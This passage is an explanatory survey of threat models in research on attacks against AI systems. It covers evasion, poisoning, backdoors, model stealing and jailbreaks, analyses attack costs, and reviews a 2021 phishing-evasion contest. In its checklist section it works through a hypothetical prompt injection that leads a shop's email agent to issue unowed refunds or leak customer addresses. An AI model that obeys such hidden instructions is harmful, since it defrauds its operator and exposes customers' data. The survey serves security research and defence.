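# Realistic threat models in research on attacks against AI systems

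## What a threat model is, and how idealised ones became standard

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to make AI models fail, corrupt them during training, or extract secrets from them. The attackers in this literature have little in common. One is a researcher who has a complete copy of an image classifier and uses its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to calculate a change to every pixel of a photograph, too small for a viewer to notice, that makes the classifier name the wrong object. Another is a phisher who blurs the company logo on a fake login page to get it past a filter that recognises logos. The phisher needs only an image editor and a guess about what the filter looks at. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found this trick on live phishing pages.

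A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and is likely to try. An idealised setting is a test that simplifies the attacker or the target, as when the researcher with the photograph has full knowledge of a standalone model. A realistic adversary is an attacker whose goal, access, skill and budget are plausible for a named deployed system. Since 2018 several groups have urged the field to study more realistic adversaries, while others have defended worst-case and simplified tests, and both sides use terms that predate the dispute.

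### Goal, knowledge, capabilities, strategy

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade and more, builds a threat model from four parts. One part is the attacker's goal, meaning the harm they want to cause. An integrity attack gets particular inputs past the system while it keeps working for everyone else, which is what a phisher wants. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model, its training data or its users. Goals also vary in how specific they are. An attacker may accept any wrong label or may need a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

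Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model uses), the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Capabilities are what the attacker can alter, and within what limits. For example, someone disguising malware can rewrite much of the program but must keep it able to do damage. Strategy is the method the attacker chooses, given the other three.

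In the formal version, the attacker's strategy is the permitted alteration that scores highest on a function measuring how well the attack serves the goal. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the adversary acts rationally in pursuit of a given goal. The strategy in such a model is therefore the best one available, which may not be the one a hurried criminal would try first.

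Most papers use colours as shorthand for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and grey-box covers the range in between. Papers apply these terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues compared papers on the same type of attack and found that one team used "white-box" for an attacker who has the architecture and weights but not the training data, while another called nearly the same attacker "grey-box". They also found one "black-box" attacker who had ready-made models for the target's task and another who had no access even to similar data. Biggio and Roli add that no attacker is completely without knowledge, since a person attacking a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware, and so has some idea of the data it was trained on.

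"Full-knowledge attacker" and "query-only attacker" are plainer names, but "query-only" still needs a note on what the attacker gets back from a query. It may be a probability or only a label. Some platforms return nothing, or react days later through a part of the system the attacker cannot identify.

### The main attacks and what each requires

In an evasion attack, the attacker gets a malicious or altered input past a model that has already been trained. An input altered so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. The attacker must be able to submit at least one malicious or altered input. A full-knowledge attacker can also use the model's weights to design it. A query-only attacker can use the model's answers, or train a substitute model on similar data and find an input that fools the substitute, since the same input often fools the target too.

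Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters training data to change how the resulting model behaves. This requires write access to some of that data or its labels. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign only when the sign carries the trigger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by publishing a tampered model for other people to build on.

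Model stealing means copying a model's function by collecting its outputs. According to the table of attacker requirements in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has to submit inputs and observe outputs, but needs no access to the weights or the training data. The query budget limits the attacker to the number of inputs they can send before the owner intervenes or the money runs out. Studies agree on little beyond that, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate these attacks, reports that their threat models vary greatly.

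Two further attacks belong to language models. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and it requires only the ability to type to the model. In prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, meaning to turn the system against its user or operator. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, names emails, PDFs and web pages as carriers. The attacker needs a way to put text where the system will find it, and may never open an account. (Some authors also use "prompt injection" for overriding instructions typed straight into the system, and call the hidden kind "indirect".)

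### The small-perturbation problem

An image classifier takes a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and outputs a score for each possible label. The loss is a single number that is small when the correct label scores well above the others and large when it does not.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel. Each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter; where the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Developers also use gradients in training, to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, whereas the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the pixels so that it rises. Changing one pixel slightly has almost no effect, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and tiny changes that each raise the loss add up.

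The standard problem appears in Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\|d\|_p \,\le\, \varepsilon} \; L(x + d,\; y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss and *d* the change, with one number for each pixel. The expression ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The subscript *p* sets how size is measured. With *p* = ∞, size is the biggest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change a little. With *p* = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. With *p* = 0, it is the number of pixels altered, each of which may change completely. What counts as "small" is partly a convention. A leading defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a standard test in the field, was built for *p* = ∞ and ε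 = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a viewer can see changes of that size.

Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in general, so researchers approximate it. They repeatedly compute the gradient, take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring the change back within the limit if it has gone over. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after each has been altered this way. A poor search for *d* overstates robust accuracy, and many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

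The formula has no term for the attacker's effort, so a change that takes a specialist a month counts the same as one that takes a minute. It also leaves out the rest of the AI system, meaning the filters, tools, data sources, permissions, accounts and human reviewers around the model. In the formula, *x* + *d* goes straight into the model, but a deployed system usually rescales, filters or screens the input first. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in network intrusion detection, traffic matching a known signature can take a separate route and never reach a model.

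The usual threat model reduces the attacker's goal to causing a wrong label. The attacker must work with an image *x* drawn at random from the same data as the test set, and cannot choose a different one. A phisher, by contrast, builds the page from scratch and cares only that the filter lets it through and that the victim types in a password.

### From spam filters to agents

The field began with real, active adversaries. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, the kind that adds up a weight for each word. The attacker misspells the words that count most towards spam and adds words that count most against it, and the message stays readable. Spammers were doing much the same by guesswork. In 2005 they began putting their text in attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures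 of known spam images and with text recognition, and spammers then added random noise to the images. Poisoning research has similar roots. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers.

Gradient-based attacks came in through research on malware detection. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion they could conceive, which succeeded on 0.025% of the samples. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear mathematics, which seemed too complex for an attacker to invert. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that an attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient shows which features to change, and they used the gradient to evade nonlinear detectors and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to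 show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

The discovery that made the subject famous came from outside security research. Szegedy and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2013, were studying what deep networks for object recognition had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label and expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

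Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then proposed a benchmark that measures errors within a fixed distance of each test image. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones. The benchmark is convenient because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel the images. *Position* (2025), a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, adds that the setting applies to many types of model, that its attacks are easy to construct, and that it roughly corresponds to what people can perceive.

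*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) dates the "standard" threat model from a gradient method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. The method defeated the best defences of the day and became the basis for many later attacks. Competitions then awarded points for raising or lowering robust accuracy. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could identify well over fifty defence papers that fit one common set of rules and cited security as their motive. The field's main focus had moved far from spam. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% tested on images and 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

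Researchers then turned to language models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) gathered 72 papers centred on large language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 alone. A jailbreaker can type anything, so limiting how much an attacker may change the input makes little sense. More recent attacks target agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of these attacks, found them under labels such as tool poisoning (tampering with the software an agent relies on), memory poisoning (tampering with its stored notes) and malicious skills (tampering with its add-on instructions). Researchers still often test on simplified targets. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers 34 works on systems that search the web and write up what they find; 55.9% tested on simulated or offline collections of documents,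 and 32.4% on the real web.

### What the recommendation asks for

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to name at least one real system that the rules fit, and to say what input the attacker starts from and what the attacker may do to it. It is easy to check whether a paper does this. After examining deployed products with full access to their workings, Evtimov and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft, asked that threat models cover the whole system and weigh the effort an attack takes against what the attacker gains.

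Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff of Meta and Norton, want every threat model to state what the attacker knows about each component and can do to it, and to estimate the costs to both attacker and defender, including human time. They also ask companies and universities to work together, and researchers to publish their code in a climate where mistakes are treated as something to learn from. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, then called for threat models that match the access outsiders actually get.

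None of them wants researchers to wait until an attack has appeared in the wild before studying it. Gilmer and colleagues accept work on hypothetical future threats and ask only that researchers favour situations with a real-world motive. They also exempt research on small perturbations done for other purposes, such as understanding how networks generalise. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, and say that a paper that ignores their advice is still a valid contribution. Grosse and colleagues say they do not mean to assign blame, and report that all six attacks they examined are relevant in practice.

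A realistic attacker need not be a weak one. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against imagining an attacker so constrained that only an elaborate method will work, when a simple one would reach the same goal. Where a developer has published the model, it is realistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of it.

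## The case for studying realistic adversaries

People who want more realistic threat models object to papers that present a defence as an improvement in security without saying which attackers it protects against. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to give a real example of every set of attack rules they study for security reasons. People who hold this view don't claim that idealised attacks fail, and Apruzzese and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that models are vulnerable.

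A realistic scenario can be a rough sketch. They call their scenarios sketches and admit that they don't know all the relevant facts about the systems involved. They also want scenarios in which either the attacker or the defender could win, because there is nothing left to study if one side has a practical method that always works.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. Under the tightest limit, indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an input drawn at random and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. The small-perturbation problem most closely matches this setting.

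With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker still starts from a given input but may change it as visibly as they like, provided the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a filter that compares streams with the original. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border. Pirates do alter streams this way, sometimes by filming a television screen. A harasser who posts intimate pictures of a particular person faces the same limit, because the pictures must still clearly show that person. In this case, though, the people who see the pictures are neither helping the attacker nor trying to stop the attack.

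A non-suspicious input can be anything that a human observer takes for real. Suppose a building has banned a group of people. Cameras compare faces with a list, and guards who don't know the banned faces watch for strange behaviour. Any member of the group may try any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. A sound in a television advert that makes a voice assistant unlock the door would also count, but the authors concede that this example works only if someone is in the room listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

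An attacker can change anything about a content-constrained input as long as it still carries its payload. For example, spam has to advertise something and malware has to run. Someone who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network has even more freedom, because they can choose which image to use.

Finally, some attackers face no constraint on the input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold up any physical object that works, because nobody is watching.

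The authors found scenarios for every class of attack except the indistinguishable perturbation. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, which can give them deniability or more time before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can settle for a visible one or start from a different image. The authors acknowledged that a fitting scenario might still be found.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect the resulting inputs and train a new model on them. Spammers and the people who build spam filters constantly respond to each other in this way. Most of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed instead assumed that the defender commits to one model, which must then withstand every later attack.

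### Knocking over the stop sign

Some papers on small perturbations did mention real situations. For each one, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether someone with that goal would choose that method. The best-known example is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Altering the sign this way takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers already have to handle missing signs.

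The other examples have similar problems. A driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only prompt a human review, and would do better to make the plate unreadable to both cameras and people. A forger might alter a cheque so that the bank's software reads a larger sum, but a teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it, so ordinary forgery may be more appealing. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good disguise works better than glasses that fool only the camera.

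Defences built for small perturbations can also fail to stop easy attacks, or even make them more likely to succeed. In the test set attack, the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This works on any model that makes mistakes, and several of these defences made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model. For example, users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it for fun with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

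The paper also tested the leading defence for handwritten digit recognition, a defence that nobody had broken under its own rules. An attacker who could change only the background pixels, but by any amount, made the model misclassify every altered image while leaving the digit readable. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also worked, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model.

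Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped to create the small-perturbation benchmark, disagreed with the others on some points and set out his own view in the paper. He argued that the number of errors a model makes is a poor guide to security, because an attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and carries over to other models. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might help security later. Like his co-authors, though, he wanted developers to approximate the conditions in which they would deploy a model.

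Gilmer and colleagues point to work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a model for the research they want. Spammers were misspelling telltale words, and the three built a filter that could cope with the misspellings. It would still have failed in the worst case, but it dealt with an attack that spammers were actually using.

### The attacker's view of the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues keep the usual four parts of a threat model (goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy) but apply each to every component of the system. An attacker who knows a model's weights perfectly but nothing about how the system prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system. They would drop colour terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" and have researchers write "perfect", "limited" or "zero" for each component. They would also replace the vague word "access" with read access or write access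 to a named part. Researchers would also state exactly what a query returns, since it may be only the system's final decision.

Two attacks in their review succeeded without making the AI model mislabel anything, so a threat model limited to the AI model can fail to cover attacks like these. Xiao and colleagues made pictures that turn into different pictures when software shrinks them. The model labels the shrunken picture correctly, but a person looking at the original sees something else. Nassi and colleagues showed driver-assistance systems a flat image of a person, and the cars stopped. The software responded correctly to the human outline, because its developers want it to brake for people.

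An attacker may bypass the model altogether, for example through its source code or the hardware it runs on. When a reviewer asked whether different degrees of expertise make different threat models, Apruzzese and colleagues replied that researchers should assume the attacker is an expert in the general field, such as web pages or malware. This differs from assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the target.

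Another reviewer warned them about defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. They agreed that such defences differ from ones that withstand an attacker limited to queries, but they complained that reviewers may reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, even when the authors have shown that such an attacker is likely.

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, argues for studying real targets partly because they produce better research problems. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk from his time at Google, he scored lines of work on whether they had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Work on ad blockers met all three criteria. An attacker trying to get past a content filter can make few queries and doesn't know the network's architecture or how the system processes an image before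 classifying it. An attacker targeting a malware detector may be able to make almost no queries. Researchers who test only on a standalone model with open weights never have to solve these problems.

### Costs on both sides

Knocking over a stop sign is the better attack because it is cheap and reliable. Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to make that comparison explicitly. They argue it in words and a diagram, but a formula captures the attacker's side. Out of all the available methods *m*, the attacker picks the one with the highest expected profit:

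$$\max_m \; \left(p_m \times B - C_m\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the benefit of success and *C* is the cost, which includes working time, queries, equipment and the expected penalty for getting caught. If no method is profitable, the attacker picks another victim or doesn't attack at all.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a phishing campaign earns the phisher 5,000 dollars if it gets through. Blurring the logo costs 200 dollars and works half the time, for an expected profit of 2,300 dollars. Computing an adversarial example works nine times in ten but requires 4,000 dollars' worth of specialist labour, for an expected profit of 500 dollars. The phisher therefore blurs the logo as long as that works, even though the stronger attack is feasible and profitable.

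The defender's decision depends on how attackers respond. A countermeasure pays when

$$(N_0 - N_1) \times L > D$$

where *N*₀ is the expected number of successful attacks without the countermeasure, *N*₁ the number with it, *L* the loss from each and *D* the cost of the countermeasure, including upkeep and any lost accuracy. Hardening the phishing filter against computed examples saves nothing in this case, because nobody was using them. Suppose the defender deals with blurred logos instead and cuts their success rate to one in ten. The phisher's profit from blurring drops to 300 dollars, so the computed example at 500 becomes the better choice. Many phishers will give up at that price, but the ones who stay will succeed more often than before. That is why *N*₁ has to allow for attackers changing method.

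Apruzzese and colleagues want the loss avoided to be much larger than the cost, rather than just equal to it. They also note that the attacker's gain and the defender's loss can differ greatly. In their example, an attacker gets ransomware past a commercial malware detector. If the customer pays the ransom, the attacker gains that sum, while the detector's maker, which is best placed to fix the model, may lose nothing because its contract or its insurer protects it. If the customer refuses, the attacker gains nothing and the customer still has to rebuild its systems, perhaps paying the detector's maker to help.

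Defending a model against attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who plotted how several image classifiers perform as attacks become more common. One hardened model beats an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method are present at least 7.1% of the time. Below that rate, its extra mistakes on ordinary images outweigh its better performance under attack. Another hardened model is more robust than the undefended one but is not the best choice at any rate of attack.

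Research papers seldom report how much working time an attack takes. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort. A researcher could estimate that effort from the time it took to write the attack's code, using the dated record of changes that programmers usually keep, though Apruzzese and colleagues call this estimate imperfect.

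Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the same point about labour on Twitter in 2022. He said that most of the work lay in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern, not in computing an adversarial example. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force them to rewrite the tool. Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns*, answered that the research makes attacks harder, and that his own group had only wanted to show that some detection methods were insecure, not to get past a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about attackers who work at scale, while most papers assume a subtle one. Berlin was also betting on his own company's product and offered no test.

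### The 2021 phishing-evasion contest

A 2021 contest left unusually good records of what an attack requires. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced that contestants would attack a set of phishing detectors from 6 August to 17 September. The security company CUJO AI built the detectors, and its *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives the rules and results. Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to change the code of each so that seven models rated it as probably harmless, while the page looked exactly the same in a browser. They earned a point for each model that each page got past, for a maximum of 70. The organisers broke ties by the number of queries, and submitting a full set of pages used 70 queries.

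Four of the nine entrants scored 70, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Research usually measures an attacker's effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winning attack took the least effort. Two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky carried it out, and they made their last submission on day 42, the final day. Ryan Reeves, who came third, worked alone and finished on day 12.

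The table uses illustrative prices of one cent per query and 400 dollars per day of labour. It counts a day of labour for each person for every day from the start of the contest to the last submission.

| Place | Queries | Query bill (dollars) | People | Last submission | Labour, at most (dollars) | Total, at most (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 3.20 | 2 | day 42 | 33,600 | 33,603.20 |
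| 2nd | 343 | 3.43 | unknown | day 41 | – | – |
| 3rd | 608 | 6.08 | 1 | day 12 | 4,800 | 4,806.08 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 99.82 | unknown | day 42 | – | – |

On these figures, the winning attack cost seven times as much as the one in third place. (Apruzzese and colleagues say it took eight times as long, but 84 person-days is seven times 12.) The winners used 288 fewer queries, so each query would have to cost 100 dollars for the saving to cover the extra labour. The fourth-place team automated its submissions, which Apruzzese and colleagues suspect took little human effort. If it took less than about twelve person-days, the fourth-place attack was cheaper than Reeves's, even though it used by far the most queries.

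These labour figures are upper bounds, because nobody worked on every one of those days. The winners had good reason to wait, since a public leaderboard showed them what they had to beat. If we count only the days between each team's first and last submissions, the figures are about 22 person-days for the winners and seven for Reeves, so the winners' figure is still higher.

One account from Kaspersky would make the winning attack cheaper than Reeves's, but Apruzzese and colleagues don't believe the timing it implies, since the organisers' log shows the team submitting pages on day 31. In that account, the team first considered copying the detectors by sending them a large number of pages, but as it "started working on the competition" it saw that the leader had a perfect score with only 343 queries. According to the log, that score appeared on day 41. If the team really began then, two people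 won the contest in about a day, for roughly 800 dollars. In a longer version, also from Kaspersky, the team noticed the score after it had entered, which fits the log better.

So the reversal is likely but not certain, because the comparison depends almost entirely on how long people worked, which the query count doesn't measure. At these prices, the queries for each of the four perfect scores cost at most 100 dollars, a quarter of one person's daily pay.

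Expertise also helped the contestants more than queries or inside knowledge did. CUJO AI's own testers used about 5,000 queries to reach the maximum score, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked. The entrant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points. The Kaspersky team, which worked on phishing detection professionally, drew on tricks it had seen criminals use and used no adversarial machine learning techniques "per se". It guessed from the scores that the detectors reacted to an unusual mix of characters, and it hid each phishing page, in encoded form, among verses from the Bible.

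Another Kaspersky team did try such techniques in the contest's malware track. It trained a substitute model and used gradients to adjust malicious files until the model classified them as harmless. The files also fooled other models that the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six detectors in the contest caught them. The team then switched to making malicious files resemble a particular clean file. This worked much better, but the team finished only sixth because some of the altered files no longer ran properly. A year earlier, as Apruzzese and colleagues recount, the winners of a similar contest had got all 50 of their malware samples past every detector by embedding them in other programs.

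These contests still differ from crime. The phishing detectors returned a probability for every page, which is far more than a phisher usually learns. They also looked only at the page's code, and Kaspersky notes that real products don't rely on the code alone. The scoring gave contestants a reason to limit their queries, and a criminal might not have that reason. In 2022 the organisers stopped counting queries towards the score, but CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the winner of the phishing track still did not use the most queries.

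### A checklist for a realistic adversary

The two position papers and the contest suggest seven things to settle before calling an adversary realistic. The table below applies them to a hypothetical online shop, where an AI agent reads customer email, looks up orders and can refund up to 100 dollars without asking staff.

| Item | What to establish | The shop's email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker gains, in their own terms | Refunds that the shop doesn't owe, or other customers' addresses |
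| Access | What they can read or change in each component | They can send email and become a customer, but can't see the agent's instructions or alter its software |
| Skill | Expertise in the field and, separately, in machine learning | Practised at refund fraud and a fluent writer, perhaps with no machine learning |
| Budget | Money, working time and number of tries | Emails cost almost nothing, but believable accounts with real orders take money and time |
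| Feedback | What comes back after a try, and how soon | A reply, a refund or silence, with no score and no reliable reason for a refusal |
| Risk of being caught | What the defender can trace or block, and the penalty | Refunds go to a payment account in somebody's name, and the shop can close accounts that claim too often |
| Cheaper alternatives | The easiest way to the same goal without attacking the model | Saying that a parcel never arrived |

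As with the knocked-over stop sign, the fraudster in the shop example has a cheaper alternative to attacking the AI system. Suppose that lying about a parcel costs $5 per attempt and gets the full $100 refund four times in ten, for an expected profit of $35. Prompt injection might work six times in ten but take $30 worth of preparation, for an expected profit of $30, so a sensible fraudster would lie instead.

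Now suppose the shop removes the limit on refunds, and an attacker can use hidden instructions to extract 1,000 dollars. Prompt injection is then worth 570 dollars a try, while an attacker who uses the lie still gains only the price of a parcel. The model is as easy to fool as before, but the change to the agent's permissions has made the attack realistic. Restoring the limit might protect the shop better than retraining the model would.

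The best method of attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Lying about a lost parcel won't reveal other customers' addresses, so an attacker who wants those may find prompt injection easiest. If the shop built its agent on a published model, the attacker can practice on a private copy as often as they like, though they would still have to guess the shop's instructions, filters and refund rules.

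A researcher who follows the checklist would give an attacker who lies and one who injects prompts the same accounts and time, then compare how much money each gets from the shop. Measuring how often the model obeys hidden instructions would not show whether attackers have a reason to use them.

### Whether realism looks backward

A threat model based on what attacks cost today may be out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out powerful future adversaries who target the models inside real systems. If researchers studied only what criminals already do, defenders would be unprepared for new attacks.

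But a realistic adversary only has to be plausible, and the shop could fill in the checklist before it launched its agent. By the cost argument, a dormant attack could come into use when costs or rewards change. In the phishing example, the expensive method became worthwhile once the defender had dealt with the cheap one. At the shop, a bigger prize made the attack worthwhile. Falling costs would have the same effect, and the contest figures suggest that labor is the cost to watch. If software had reduced the winners' 84 person-days to two, their bill would have dropped from about 33,600 dollars to about 800, whereas free queries would have saved them 3.20 dollars.

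This scheme can include very rich attackers. When a reviewer brought up hostile states, Apruzzese and colleagues answered that a paper may assume such an attacker but should say so, because readers would then judge the costs differently. They added that even states have limited resources.

The objection still has some force, because people are bad at predicting what attacks will cost. Once someone has paid to automate an attack, others may be able to copy the tool for almost nothing, so a method can go from unused to common with little warning. Defenders may also miss attacks that are already happening. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain whether a phisher computed a deceptive image or guessed well. And the maker of a car or a door lock has to plan many years ahead without knowing what attacks will cost over that time.

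A cost-based threat model at least lets researchers calculate the price at which its recommendations stop holding. With the original phishing figures, blurring the logo is the attacker's better choice only while the computed example costs more than 2,200 dollars. Below that price, a defender who ignored the computed example has made a mistake.

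## The case for studying worst-case and idealised adversaries

A defender who relies on an estimate of what an attack costs has to keep that estimate up to date. Researchers who study worst-case adversaries want defences that hold even when the estimate is wrong, so they assume an attacker with more knowledge and computing power than most criminals have. Many of them also argue for studying simplified problems, because they can measure progress on them.

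Some researchers have argued for both sides. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues and also *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the classic guide to worst-case testing. Nicholas Carlini praised work on real targets in his talk, but he also co-wrote that guide and two later papers that argue for studying strong attackers or well-defined problems.

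### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to AI: anyone who tests a defence should assume that the attacker knows its design, even if outsiders can only send queries to the model. Designs leak, and some developers publish their models' weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that if a defence relies on secrecy, one leak puts the whole system at risk.

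The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues say that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the output they receive. By this standard, the weights of a large language model make a poor secret. Replacing them may mean another training run costing millions of dollars, and model stealing can copy at least part of what they do.

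Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and David Wagner once used such an attacker to show that some defences failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose explicit, and ask others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

Apruzzese and colleagues defend work on attackers with limited knowledge, and they expect some readers to object that it violates Kerckhoffs's principle. But they also hold that no security mechanism stops an attacker with enough resources, though it can increase the resources an attack requires, including those needed to find out how the system works.

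The advantage an attacker gains from full knowledge of a system varies. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found a much smaller gap between full-knowledge and query-only attacks than earlier estimates had suggested. Where the gap is small, a full-knowledge test exaggerates the danger only slightly, and keeping the design secret gives little protection.

### Three reasons to measure robustness

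Security is the first of three reasons that Carlini and colleagues give for measuring robustness. People will attack a system as long as they gain from its mistakes, for instance by getting an advert past an ad blocker. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the common example of altered road signs may matter little in practice, since few people stand to make money from harming self-driving cars.

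Another reason is reliability. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so testers would almost certainly take the system for one that never fails. An adversarial search looks for the failure directly. If a powerful adversary can't make the system misbehave, bad luck probably won't either. (The reverse doesn't hold: an adversary may find a failure that chance would practically never produce.)

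The third reason is to compare machines with people. Programs beat the best human players at Go and label photographs about as well as people do, yet small changes to the photographs can reduce a program's accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines and people make these decisions in fundamentally different ways, although they note that some adversarial examples also fool people in a hurry.

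The demand for realistic attackers applies only to the first reason, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted research with other aims. Carlini and colleagues agree that the aim should determine the test. Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who can't see the model needs a very different evaluation from someone measuring the worst case for a car's vision system. But Carlini and colleagues want a threat model in both cases. If a paper calls a model "robust" without saying to what, either no experiment or any experiment can contradict the claim.

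### The containment argument

The main argument for worst-case testing in security is that a strong enough defence makes it unnecessary to predict what attackers will do. Let *A* be the set of attacks in the idealised test and *R* the set that real attackers can carry out. Risk(*a*, *f*) is the risk that attack *a* poses to system *f*, taken here as its chance of success. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the risk from the worst admissible attack:

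$$\text{Robustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in A} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

The symbol "sup" (supremum) means the highest value over the whole set, or the value that the attacks approach if none quite reaches it. If every realistic attack belongs to the idealised set, then

$$R \subseteq A \;\Rightarrow\; \sup_{a \in R} \text{Risk}(a, f) \;\le\; \sup_{a \in A} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

because the worst attack in part of a set can't be worse than the worst in the whole set. Take the phisher from the cost example, whose campaign earns 5,000 dollars if it gets through. If no attack in the idealised set succeeds more than 5% of the time, no method open to the phisher can bring in more than 250 dollars on average, before costs. The defender knows this without having to ask what specialist labour costs or which trick is in fashion.

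Studying the worst case works well when attackers differ only in what they know about the model. An attacker with full knowledge can ignore the weights and do whatever a query-only attacker does, so a defence that stops the full-knowledge attacker also stops the query-only one, provided both are allowed to make the same changes to the input.

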